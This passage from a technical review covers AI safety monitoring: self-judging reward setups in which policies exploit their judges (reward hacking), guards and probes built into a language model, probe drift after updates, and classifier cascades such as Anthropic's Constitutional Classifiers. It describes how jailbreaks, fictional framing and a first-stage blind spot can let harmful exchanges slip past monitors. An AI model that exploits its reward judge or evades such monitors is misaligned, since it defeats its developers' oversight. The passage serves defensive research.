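Most of this repair can also be applied to language models. Locking a judge, comparing it with a newer version and sending selected answers to an outside judge require only one score per answer. Scoring at different noise levels can't be applied, because these models write text one token at a time. Chen and Pan suggest scoring partly written answers instead, but they didn't test this.

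*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar failure in text. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and was trained with DPO on those preferences. Over training, it went from accepting 72% of its answers to accepting 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was unusually low because the answer format kept the model from working through the problems.

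Exploitation of the judge played a large part. Zhou gave a frozen copy of the original judge wrong answers from before and after training, and it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Judges from other model families were also more likely to accept the later wrong answers, which is consistent with correlated errors. Training the Qwen policy against a Llama judge still left the acceptance rate 40 percentage points above the policy's accuracy.

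The problem is smaller when the policy is usually right. In the formula for average reward, the reward can exceed the share of good answers, g, by at most 1 − g. When Zhou let the model reason, it answered about 84% of a harder set of problems correctly, so the gap could be at most about 16 points. The measured gap was about 9 points.

Collapse also doesn't happen in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs developed inflated rewards. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a merged judge is safe.

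#### Making the judge commit first

Zhou found a fix that keeps the same model as judge but changes how it judges. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and then assess the policy's answer, but about 1% when it had to write down its own final answer before comparing the two. In another test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and training on the resulting verdicts prevented the inflation.

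Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. In Zhou's test, the judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, far more than the policy got right in its restricted format. On programming tasks, committing first helped a judge with 8 billion weights but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse. The method also needs final answers that are easy to compare, so it would be harder to use on essays or open-ended advice.

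#### Longer runs and other self-made rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, found that self-made rewards often help on small problem sets but tend to fail in longer training. When one study tested several such rewards at larger scale, all eventually collapsed, even the most stable by about 1,000 steps. In one run that rewarded the model for matching its own majority answer, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

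The survey also describes a case in which freezing the scorer didn't help. When the reward was the model's confidence in its own answer, the policy exploited a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the policy still worked at 150. Other studies found that the changing scorer failed in longer runs, so a short test can favour a shared judge that would fail later.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) studied why majority-vote rewards collapse when training covers many problems. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learning on one problem also changed the model's answers to others. Removing the direction in the weights that the problems shared prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. This is direct evidence that weight sharing can spread an error through a self-rewarding model, although the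 sharing was between problems rather than between a policy and a separate judge.

Outside checks helped in several language-model studies in the survey, but the amount needed varied widely. In one study, correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. In another, where the policy had learned to exploit a faulty checker, using a trusted checker every 2 steps prevented collapse, but using it every 10 steps didn't. Chen and Pan's rate of 1 image in 16 is therefore not a safe default for language models.

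### When joint training succeeds

Sharing weights causes much less trouble when the rewards come from outside the model. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with known answers. They trained some models only to solve problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. In both cases, a program compared the output with the right answer and supplied the reward.

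Training a model to judge improved its problem solving about as much as training it to solve problems. Across six benchmarks, the smallest model averaged 21.7% after learning to judge and 20.2% after learning to solve. The largest, with 7 billion weights, averaged 38.4% after learning to judge and 38.9% after learning to solve, but the version that learned to judge used only about a quarter as many tokens. Training one model on both tasks worked better than training it only to solve problems.

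In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues measured how training a judge's weights only on solving problems affects its judging. Its accuracy at judging another model's solutions changed by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points for the three model sizes. This side effect was unpredictable, but they could correct it by training the judge on reliable labels.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes another apparent success, a 2025 method called RARO. RARO trains a policy and a judge against each other, with shared weights, and performs well without a task-specific verifier. Such methods typically train the judge to distinguish the policy's answers from human or expert examples, so the judge has outside evidence even though no program checks the answers.

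DeepSeek and Moonshot also combined self-judging with tasks that a program could check, which may have helped keep their merged judges usable. But the experiments that measured rewriting and collapse used much smaller models. The survey found that 44 of 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics, and that few policies had more than 32 billion weights. These experiments did not test how quickly a frontier model's shared judge would drift on subjective tasks, or how much outside scoring would prevent that drift.

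## Guard classifiers built into the model they guard

A guard classifier can share a policy's computation without the drift that affects shared judges, because developers can attach the guard after training and freezing the policy. Since 2025, several teams have built guards this way, mainly to avoid running a second model on every token.

### From written verdicts to probes

Meta's Llama Guard models read a prompt or a finished answer and generate a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". That works badly for streaming, because the guard would have to generate a new verdict after every token of the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that produces scores instead. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two classification heads, which are small output layers on top of the guard's network. One head labels the user's prompt, and the other labels each token of the answer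 as safe, unsafe or controversial as soon as the guarded model produces it.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) applies the same idea to a small guard with 0.8 billion weights and a head of 2,048 weights. Each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so one pass over an answer gives a verdict for every place where the software could stop the answer.

Both guards still need a second network to compute the activations that the head reads. The policy has already computed activations for the same tokens, and a probe reads those instead. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

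p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. If h contains 4,096 numbers, the probe performs about 8,000 operations per token, while a policy with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion.

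A prompt has many tokens, so a probe also needs a way to combine them. Cunningham and colleagues compared three. One averages the activations over the whole prompt. Another keeps a moving average of the scores,

new average = 0.5 × current score + 0.5 × previous average

and uses its highest value as the verdict. Suppose a prompt of 2,000 tokens contains 20 consecutive tokens that score 0.9, while the rest score 0.1. A plain average of the scores would be about 0.11, so the dangerous passage would almost disappear. The moving average climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 over the first three dangerous tokens and soon approaches 0.9.

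The last method appends a question about whether the text contains harmful biological information and reads the activations at the end of the question. The question encourages the policy to gather the relevant evidence in one place, but it also makes the policy process extra tokens.

### Retraining a copy of the last layer

A linear probe can detect harm only if the policy's activations already encode it in a simple form. Developers can relax this limit by copying the policy's last layer and retraining the copy as a classifier. The text passes through the lower layers once, and then the original last layer generates the answer while the copy classifies the prompt.

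Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with probes and with separate classifiers of four sizes, all from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained the checks on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. Anthropic keeps the models' design confidential, so the compute figures for the built-in checks in this table are illustrative.

| Built-in check on prompts | Extra computation | How well it detected harmful prompts |
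|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | About 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier that adds 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | About 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | About 3% | Between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | About 4% | About the same as a separate classifier that adds 25% |

Retraining up to 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. This suggests that the policy's lower layers already compute most of what a classifier needs, which is the main technical argument for building the classifier into the policy.

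The comparison may overstate how well the built-in checks perform. Attackers wrote some of the test prompts to target other models, without knowing about these checks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. They also note that the small separate classifiers might have improved with more training data.

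### ToRA: a checker that runs alongside the policy

A retrained last layer can use only what the lower layers pass up to it. ToRA, the adapter that Zibakhsh and colleagues built for models on a user's own machine, adapts the whole upper half of the network. A chip can multiply the same block of weights by several lists of numbers at once, each as one row of the calculation. ToRA uses this to add the checker as an extra row whenever the policy produces a token.

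Qwen3-0.6B, the policy in the main experiments, has 28 layers. Each step works like this:

1. The newest token passes through the lower 14 layers once.
2. In the next layer, the calculation splits into two rows. The policy's row continues with the original weights, and the checker's row uses the same weights plus a small correction.
3. Both rows look up earlier tokens in the policy's KV cache. The checker computes its own key and value for the newest token but then discards them, so it never builds a second cache.
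4. The policy's row produces probabilities for the next token, and the checker's row produces the probability that the text so far is harmful. If this passes a threshold, the software can stop the answer.

The correction uses a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Where the policy multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W, the checker computes

Wx + s × B(Ax)

where A and B are small matrices and s sets the size of their effect. Suppose W turns 1,000 numbers into 3,000, which takes 3 million weights. In ToRA, A squeezes the 1,000 numbers into 8 and B expands those 8 into 3,000. Together they have 32,000 weights, about 1% as many as W.

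Sharing weights saves little time unless the chip also loads them only once. When Zibakhsh and colleagues ran the two calculations one after the other, the checker added about 51% to the delay per token. Standard code for handling two rows together cut the added delay to 15–21%. They had to write their own GPU code to bring it below 4%.

#### How ToRA compares with a guard and a probe

The researchers compared ToRA with the 0.6-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard's streaming guard and SingProbe. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes SingProbe as a guardrail that uses the policy's activations to monitor the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk of invented facts.

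The table reports accuracy as F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful cases caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detection figures come from 813 unsafe answers, with each checker's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe answers in a validation set.

| | Separate streaming guard | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
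| Extra delay per token | 84–89% | 1–2% | 3–4% |
| Extra memory at about 8,000 tokens | About 2 GiB | About 6 MiB | About 9 MiB |
| Average F1 on prompts | 84.6 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
| Average F1 on complete answers | 80.4 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| Unsafe answers detected while streaming | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Typical lag after harmful text begins | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |

ToRA missed about 133 of the unsafe answers, compared with 124 for the separate guard and 229 for the probe. The probe missed more partly because of where its threshold was set. At the same thresholds, on a different set of safe answers, the probe flagged 4.8%, compared with 8.3% for ToRA and 8.6% for the guard. SingProbe also did best on a benchmark created by its developers, although the same language model had labelled both that benchmark and SingProbe's training data.

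Zibakhsh and colleagues tested whether adapting the upper layers helped by training another probe on ToRA's data, using the same three layers as SingProbe. It reached an F1 of 72.5 on answers, compared with 81.5 for ToRA under the same training conditions. In a model this small, the activations used to write text seem to be a poor basis for judging safety without further processing.

The training labels mattered even more for streaming. Safety datasets usually label a whole answer without marking where the harm begins. The researchers used Qwen3Guard's streaming model to find that point in harmful answers, then labelled 128 positions in each training answer. Without those extra positions, ToRA detected only 19.9% of unsafe answers while streaming, though its F1 on complete answers hardly changed. Because ToRA learned partly from Qwen3Guard, the guard it was compared with, an operator who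 used both might find that they make many of the same mistakes.

#### Why the saving shrinks for larger policies

The 84–89% delay comes from pairing a guard with a policy of the same size, which few operators of large models would do. If the time per token grew in proportion to the number of weights in the policy, the same guard would add only about 6% to the delay of a policy with 8 billion weights. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, since large models tend to use the chip more efficiently. ToRA's overhead grows with the policy because it runs half of the policy's layers again. It added about 3% on a model with 1.7 billion weights.

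The experiments also covered only one user at a time and measured ToRA's accuracy only on the 0.6-billion-weight model. They are convincing evidence for using ToRA in a small assistant on a laptop, but weaker evidence for using it in a data centre.

### PGuard: a built-in guard on a server

In *PGuard*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Alibaba, tested a built-in guard on much larger policy models, with up to 122 billion weights. The guard reads activations from three of the policy model's layers and doesn't rerun any of them.

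The layer with the clearest evidence of harm can vary from token to token, so PGuard weighs the three layers afresh each time. It calculates a score for each layer with the same kind of weighted sum that a linear probe uses, and turns the scores into shares:

share of layer i = e^(score of i) ÷ (sum of e^score over the three layers)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. PGuard mixes the layers' activations in these proportions and passes the result to a classification head.

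The researchers built three versions of the head. The first is stateless and judges each token's mixture on its own. The second compares the current token with several moving averages of the activations, some short-term and some long-term. The third uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that carries a summary of the answer from token to token and learns how much of it to replace. On answers from the 9-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, F1 was 0.795 for the stateless head, 0.833 with moving averages and 0.860 with the GRU. Keeping track of the answer so far can help, even though each token's activations already reflect earlier text.

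#### Overhead

On the largest policy, with the server handling eight requests at a time, PGuard reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 0.8% to 2.3%, depending on the head and prompt length. In a test that pushed a graphics processor to its limit, the GRU version added 3.6% overhead to serving.

Much of the work went into keeping the guard from delaying the policy. For example, PGuard can wait ten tokens between scores and send each score to the application while the policy continues. The moving averages or GRU summary still update at every token, so the guard doesn't skip any text, but up to nine tokens can pass between checks.

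This would be hard to match even with a small separate guard. The largest policy is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 10 billion weights per token. A separate guard the size of HaloGuard 2.0 would add about 8% to the computation if it read the same text, and one with 8 billion weights would add about 80%.

#### Accuracy and false alarms

The table compares PGuard with three separate guards on text. The last two columns show how often each guard flagged harmless text that sounds harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

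| Guard | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming, 8B | 0.834 | 0.830 | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, written verdicts, 8B | 0.814 | 0.866 | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 0.833 | 0.881 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| PGuard on Qwen3-8B, moving averages | 0.827 | 0.858 | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B, GRU | 0.836 | 0.860 | 13.7% | 4.4% |
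| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B, stateless | 0.822 | 0.795 | 16.1% | 6.4% |

PGuard's F1 score is about the same as a separate guard's on prompts and close to the best separate guard's on answers. False alarms are a bigger problem. PGuard's GRU version flagged 4.4% of these harmless answers, nearly ten times the rate of Qwen3Guard's streaming model. The gap was much smaller on more ordinary conversations, where PGuard's versions flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of answers and the separate guards flagged 0.9% to 5.8%. An operator whose users often discuss medicine, security or crime would notice the difference most.

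Building the guard into a larger model didn't reliably improve it. With the GRU head, F1 on text answers was 0.860 on the 9-billion-weight model and 0.857 on the 122-billion-weight one. On prompts about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the stateless version scored 0.833 on the smaller model and 0.765 on the larger. The best separate guard in the test scored 0.755, so built-in guards are not always weaker than separate ones.

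Lin and colleagues also found that, of the unsafe answers PGuard detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. This would let an operator stop most of them early. But some of these early flags may be reactions to the user's request, since the activations reflect the prompt as well as the answer. A flag triggered by the request would also stop an answer that was about to turn into a refusal.

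### ADTGuard and the cost of a more complex head

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took the selection of layers further by picking four of the policy's layers for each token. It combines the evidence across those layers and over the course of the answer, and has about 16 million trainable weights. In a streaming test on Qwen3-8B, it beat four separate guards on four of five datasets, though the researchers had trained a new ADTGuard, and adapted the separate guards, for each dataset.

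ADTGuard learns to mark where harm begins without help from another model. Training starts by labelling every token of a harmful answer as harmful, then gradually shifts the labels towards the places where the detector's risk score rose in the previous round. On a test with 467 safe answers and 533 unsafe ones, this cut false alarms from 137 to 38 but raised missed unsafe answers from 10 to 31. The detector supplies part of its own training signal, as the self-judging policies did, but outside labels still determine which answers count as harmful, and training does not change the policy.

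ADTGuard's extra machinery increased the time for a request with 1,024 output tokens from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, about 12%. The added 2.33 milliseconds per token is roughly what the small separate guard added in the ToRA experiments (2.3 to 3.5 milliseconds). The two tests used different graphics processors and software, so the results don't establish which design is faster. They do show that reusing the policy's activations doesn't guarantee that a guard will add little delay.

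### How independent a built-in guard is

A frozen policy can't learn to exploit its guard unless a developer later trains it on the guard's scores. But these guards depend on the policy for their evidence. A separate guard processes the text with its own network, whereas a probe receives only the policy's internal representation of it. ToRA is slightly less constrained because it adapts the upper layers, but it still looks up every earlier token in the policy's cache. If the policy's representations don't reflect that a story contains working instructions for a weapon, the guard has little evidence for flagging it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest role-play and fictional framing as possible examples.

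However, a policy can fail without its guard failing too. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, a prompt might get the policy to answer a harmful request while leaving activations that a probe can still recognise as a sign of danger. Cunningham and colleagues offer some indirect support. Their test set included about 2,500 prompts that had already drawn harmful answers from a Claude model, though not the one the probes were reading. On the whole set, the best probes still performed about as well as a small separate classifier.

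The same researchers found that putting a check that uses little compute in front of a large classifier sometimes gave slightly better results than the classifier alone. They think the two made partly different errors, so that the first check removed some of the classifier's false alarms. The result is encouraging for combining guards, but it doesn't measure how often a guard and its policy fail on the same request. For that, developers would need to calculate the guard's miss rate only on prompts that have already defeated the policy it reads.

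A built-in guard can at least act in time to stop a harmful answer. ADTGuard checks each token before releasing it, and PGuard passes its scores to the application, which can stop the answer or send it to a separate guard for a second check.

### What happens when the policy changes

Unlike a guard that reads only text, a built-in guard needs new work before it can be used on a model with a different internal structure. Lin and colleagues had to choose layers and train PGuard again for every policy, even within the Qwen family. Operators who use someone else's model through an API can't build this kind of guard because they have no access to the model's activations.

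Researchers are trying to reduce this work. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested whether a probe could be transferred to another model using only unlabelled, neutral text. Simple probes based on the difference between average activations transferred best. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its relation to a set of reference prompts, because these relations may change less between models than the activations themselves.

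#### Fine-tuning

Updates to the same model are a more common problem, because developers regularly fine-tune their models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two openly available models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and tested them again after 12 kinds of model update. The tests measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a positive example above a negative one.

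After quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. These drops were most common in probes for personal information and least common in probes for refusal.

The information had usually survived in a changed form. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models' activations typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Another repair needed no new labels. It ran the same prompts through the old and new models, then fitted a function that converted the new activations into the old form. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, where a fix meant recovering at least half the lost AUC or raising the AUC above 0.70.

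#### Thresholds that no longer fit

A probe can also keep its AUC and still fail in use. AUC measures only how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but an operator also needs the right scores to fall above the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the threshold flags the top 1% of them. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the probe now flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

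Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this pattern in public models. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the policy with a later version. Across 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Replacing Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model with a version trained to follow instructions raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by less than 0.006.

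The opposite failure, missing harmful prompts, is more dangerous because users won't complain about it. Between two versions of Mistral's instruction-following model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUC again hardly changed, and none of the 18 cases met Duan's criteria for a stale probe.

The two studies disagree on how much AUC falls, perhaps because they used different probes. Duan read only the last token of a prompt at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens and chose the layer that worked best. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is closer to Shire and Kim's result. In four model families, a probe trained on the base model stayed about as accurate on later versions, but its threshold had to be reset for each new dataset.

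Resetting a threshold is easy. The operator keeps a set of harmless prompts, runs them through the updated policy, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. In nine tests by Shire and Kim, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 4% of its target. But a reset can't restore lost detection. After the large Mistral update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the corrected threshold, compared with 40% before the update. Realigning the activations often left the false-positive rate far from its target, so the threshold still needed a reset.

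The effect on the guard also depends on the fine-tuning data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral's base model for 100 steps on different datasets and measured the probe's false-positive rate at the layer where it was furthest from its target. General instructions raised the rate to about 1.4 times the target, while two safety datasets raised it to between 10 and 12 times. Updates meant to make the policy safer may therefore be especially likely to disrupt the guard that reads it, so operators should retest the guard before releasing them.

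## Cheap built-in checks backed by a separate classifier

Built-in guards use little extra compute, but they often raise more false alarms than the best separate guards. Several large developers therefore combine the two in a cascade, where a probe screens all traffic and a separate classifier examines only what the probe flags. Anthropic and Google DeepMind published results from such systems in January 2026, and Alibaba has tested one with PGuard.

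### What a cascade costs

If the first check costs c1 per exchange, the second costs c2, and the first passes on a share p of the traffic, the expected cost is

c1 + p × c2

Suppose a probe adds 0.1% to the cost of running the policy, and a classifier would add 25% if it ran on all traffic. If the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, the two together add 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%. Nearly all of that comes from the classifier, so the total depends mainly on how much traffic the probe escalates. Escalating 20% would raise the total to 5.1%.

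The formula treats all exchanges as equally long. If the probe flags long conversations more often than short ones, p has to be the share of tokens in flagged exchanges, and the actual compute is higher. An operator also needs spare classifier capacity, because a wave of suspicious prompts can push p well above its average.

The first check has to use very little compute for a cascade to save much. If it uses a third as much as the second, the cascade can save at most two thirds of the compute needed to run the second check on all traffic, however little it escalates.

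### The limit set by the first stage

The classifier never sees an exchange that the probe lets through. If the probe flags a share r of harmful exchanges, and the classifier confirms a share s of those, the cascade catches

r × s

Since s can't exceed 1, the cascade catches at most r, the share of harmful exchanges that the probe flags. If the probe flags 90% of them, even a perfect classifier would leave 10% undetected.

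How the two overseers are combined matters as much as how good they are. If a probe and a classifier each miss 10% of harmful exchanges, independently of each other, and both read everything and either can block, the joint-miss formula gives a miss rate of 1%. In a cascade where both must agree to block, the same pair misses 19% but raises fewer false alarms. If the probe wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the classifier 1%, the cascade blocks 0.05% of them, compared with about 6% when either can block.

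Developers can raise the limit by lowering the probe's threshold. A flag only triggers a second check, so the probe can flag far more traffic than users would tolerate as refusals. This helps with harmful exchanges that score slightly too low, but not much with an attack that the probe scores as harmless, because catching it would require escalating almost everything.

Adding a separate classifier in this way may therefore not protect against a prompt that defeats the policy and its probe together, because nothing would call the classifier, even though it would be working normally.

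### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

#### The first generation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. One classifier read the user's prompt, and another read the answer as the model wrote it, without seeing the prompt. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what to allow. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

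According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to compute costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field.

#### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced these costs. The researchers first looked for weaknesses in the old design and found attacks in which the prompt and the answer could each look harmless alone. Such attacks also tend to make the attacked model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a difficult science benchmark, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The researchers still considered the attacks worrying because the loss varied so much that someone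 could probably find a version that weakened the model less.

They replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches of tokens, with the prompt still in its context. This used 50% more compute than their version of the old pair, because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 had to process the answers as well as the prompts.

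#### Adding a second stage, then a probe

The researchers next put a smaller classifier in front of a newer exchange classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller one used about a third as much compute and escalated about 10% of traffic. By the cascade formula, the first stage should account for 0.333 ÷ (0.333 + 0.1), or 77%, of the total compute, which matches the share they report. This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although the updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction.

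With most of the remaining cost in the first stage, the obvious step was to replace it with a probe. The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reads that model's activations during generation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores are logits, the numbers that σ turns into probabilities. If the probe's score is 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier's is −1 (27%), the final score is 0.65 (66%). A high enough probe score can therefore lead to a refusal even when the classifier labels the exchange harmless.

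#### Costs, refusals and red-teaming

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Compute, relative to the old pair | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
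|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system's 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the old pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

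Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which runs a safeguard on real traffic without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were flagged. A probe that blocked everything it escalated would refuse about 110 times as much traffic as was flagged.

In its announcement, Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. When the researchers reran the old design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the improvement is closer to a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one, so adding the probe saved a lot of compute but didn't reduce refusals.

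Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with bounties of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. The result is good, but one vulnerability is too few to rank the systems reliably. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the old pair, and each attempt had the same small chance of success, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. The campaigns also differed in four of the questions, the bounty rules, and the Claude models being guarded.

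A bounty programme can also miss attacks that better-equipped people would find. No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that got a model protected by the two-classifier cascade to answer every question, but experts outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks.

Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs unrelated to the classifiers' accuracy could create effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end. Such a bug could also occur in the handover that a cascade adds between stages.

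### Whether the probe and the classifier notice different things

Cunningham and colleagues argue that the probe adds information as well as saving compute. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe alone almost matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Averaging their two scores worked much better than using either alone, while averaging the scores of two separate classifiers helped only modestly and used more compute.

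The researchers then ranked the exchanges by each overseer's score and compared the rankings. The two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the Haiku classifier's, even though the probe was trained on the same kind of data, with labels from another Constitutional Classifier.

In a simulated cascade on these exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier together were more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. A cascade can be more robust despite the limit set by its first stage because a combined score separates harmful from harmless exchanges better, so the system can catch more attacks without refusing more ordinary traffic.

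Anthropic suggests that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is why the probe helps. The probe read Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either separate classifier, so some of the difference may come from using another model. The researchers also chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges they used to test it, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, although equal weights did nearly as well when combining the probe with the Haiku classifier. Most importantly, the joint miss rate depends on the correlation between misses, which can be high even when the correlation between scores is low.

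The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This is another reason to have a second stage, which may still allow a biology student's question after the probe flags it.

### Safeguards on newer Claude models

Anthropic has since used a similar design for cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and frontier AI development. SC Media reports that the cybersecurity safeguards first screen the model's activations, and then a classifier makes the final decision on flagged traffic.

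When the cybersecurity classifiers detect a problem, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5. After a false alarm, the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, which makes a cautious threshold easier to justify. The system card concludes that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Keeping a safeguard outside the policy's weights lets a company give different customers different restrictions without training a second model. For example, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted.

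Anthropic later published a list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't designed to block. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 said that the safety margin was wider because the new model had stronger hacking skills. The company accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work, although they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

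OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first check is a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. This classifier escalates harmless biology questions along with dangerous ones, so more traffic goes to the second check, which takes more compute. To avoid the second check, an attacker has to disguise the topic as well as the harmful intent.

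### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each prompt using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the prompt. The cascade allows prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores as attacks, and sends the rest to a prompted language model to classify. Unlike Anthropic's probe, this one can flag a prompt as harmful without a check by a second model.

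With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. At that cost, by the cascade formula, the probe escalated at most 2% of prompts to Flash. Errors were lowest when it escalated about 8%, and rose when it escalated more. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending.

The improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. It also depends on how the researchers weighted mistakes. Because real attacks are rare, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a cascade could score well mainly by avoiding false alarms.

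In this test, the second stage was also less separate than in Anthropic's system. The best cascade used Flash to check prompts meant for Flash. The judge had a fresh context and its own instructions, but it shared the policy's weights, so it could miss the same things.

#### Long prompts and deliberate attacks

The table shows how Flash and three kinds of probe each performed alone. The researchers' preferred probe scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

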